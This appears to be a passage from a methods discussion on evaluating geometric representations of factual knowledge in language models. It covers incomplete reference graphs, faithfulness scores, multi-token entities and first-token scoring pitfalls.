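In the small models, the researchers know every edge, but Wikidata and similar sources leave out many true facts. This affects some scores much more than others. A missing edge can change hop distances across the whole graph. If the reference for a six-node ring lacks the edge between nodes 5 and 0, the ring becomes a chain, and the distance between those nodes changes from one hop to five. For a perfect circle of vectors, the Spearman correlation between vector distances and hop distances would then be 0.59 instead of 1. Laplacian eigenvectors and the Dirichlet energy also depend on the list of edges.

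We can still test the edges that the reference contains. If a relation has one answer per subject, such as a country's currency, a listed answer also rules out the others. If a relation can have several answers, such as a person's occupation, an unlisted answer may be correct but missing from the reference, so we can test only the listed ones.

Another option is to compare the vectors with the model's own answers, as the faithfulness score does. This doesn't require a complete reference graph, but it tests the vectors against the model's answers even when those answers are wrong. Many studies also keep only the facts that the model gets right. GPT-J got just under half of the 9,696 factual triples that Hernandez and colleagues collected right, so their results don't cover the rest, and the set of facts kept differs from model to model.

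Entities that span several tokens cause problems at both ends of an edge. Studies of factual recall often read only the subject's last token instead of averaging over all its tokens. Everyone with the surname Adams then has the same vector in the token embedding table, and only later layers can tell them apart by bringing in the first name. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained a small model on ordinary sentences with one token per word, and linear probes found the right answer 71 per cent of the time. In a similar experiment with one token per entity, they were right more than 97 per cent of the time. A low score in a large model may therefore partly reflect how the tokeniser splits names.

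Most studies score only the first token of the object. Rohweder and colleagues asked the model where 91 people had studied, and its answer began with "University" for 54 of them. A decoder that always gave "University" would therefore have a faithfulness of 59 per cent without identifying any institution. Zhou avoided this problem by choosing answers with different first tokens and scoring the complete answer.

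To test for a global map, a researcher needs a relation whose edges are all known, such as land borders between countries. Hop distances are then reliable, but countries a few borders apart are usually also close on the globe, so a model may have learned their coordinates rather than the border graph. The informative pairs are close by one measure and far apart by the other. Norway and North Korea, for example, are far apart on the globe but separated by only two borders, because both border Russia.
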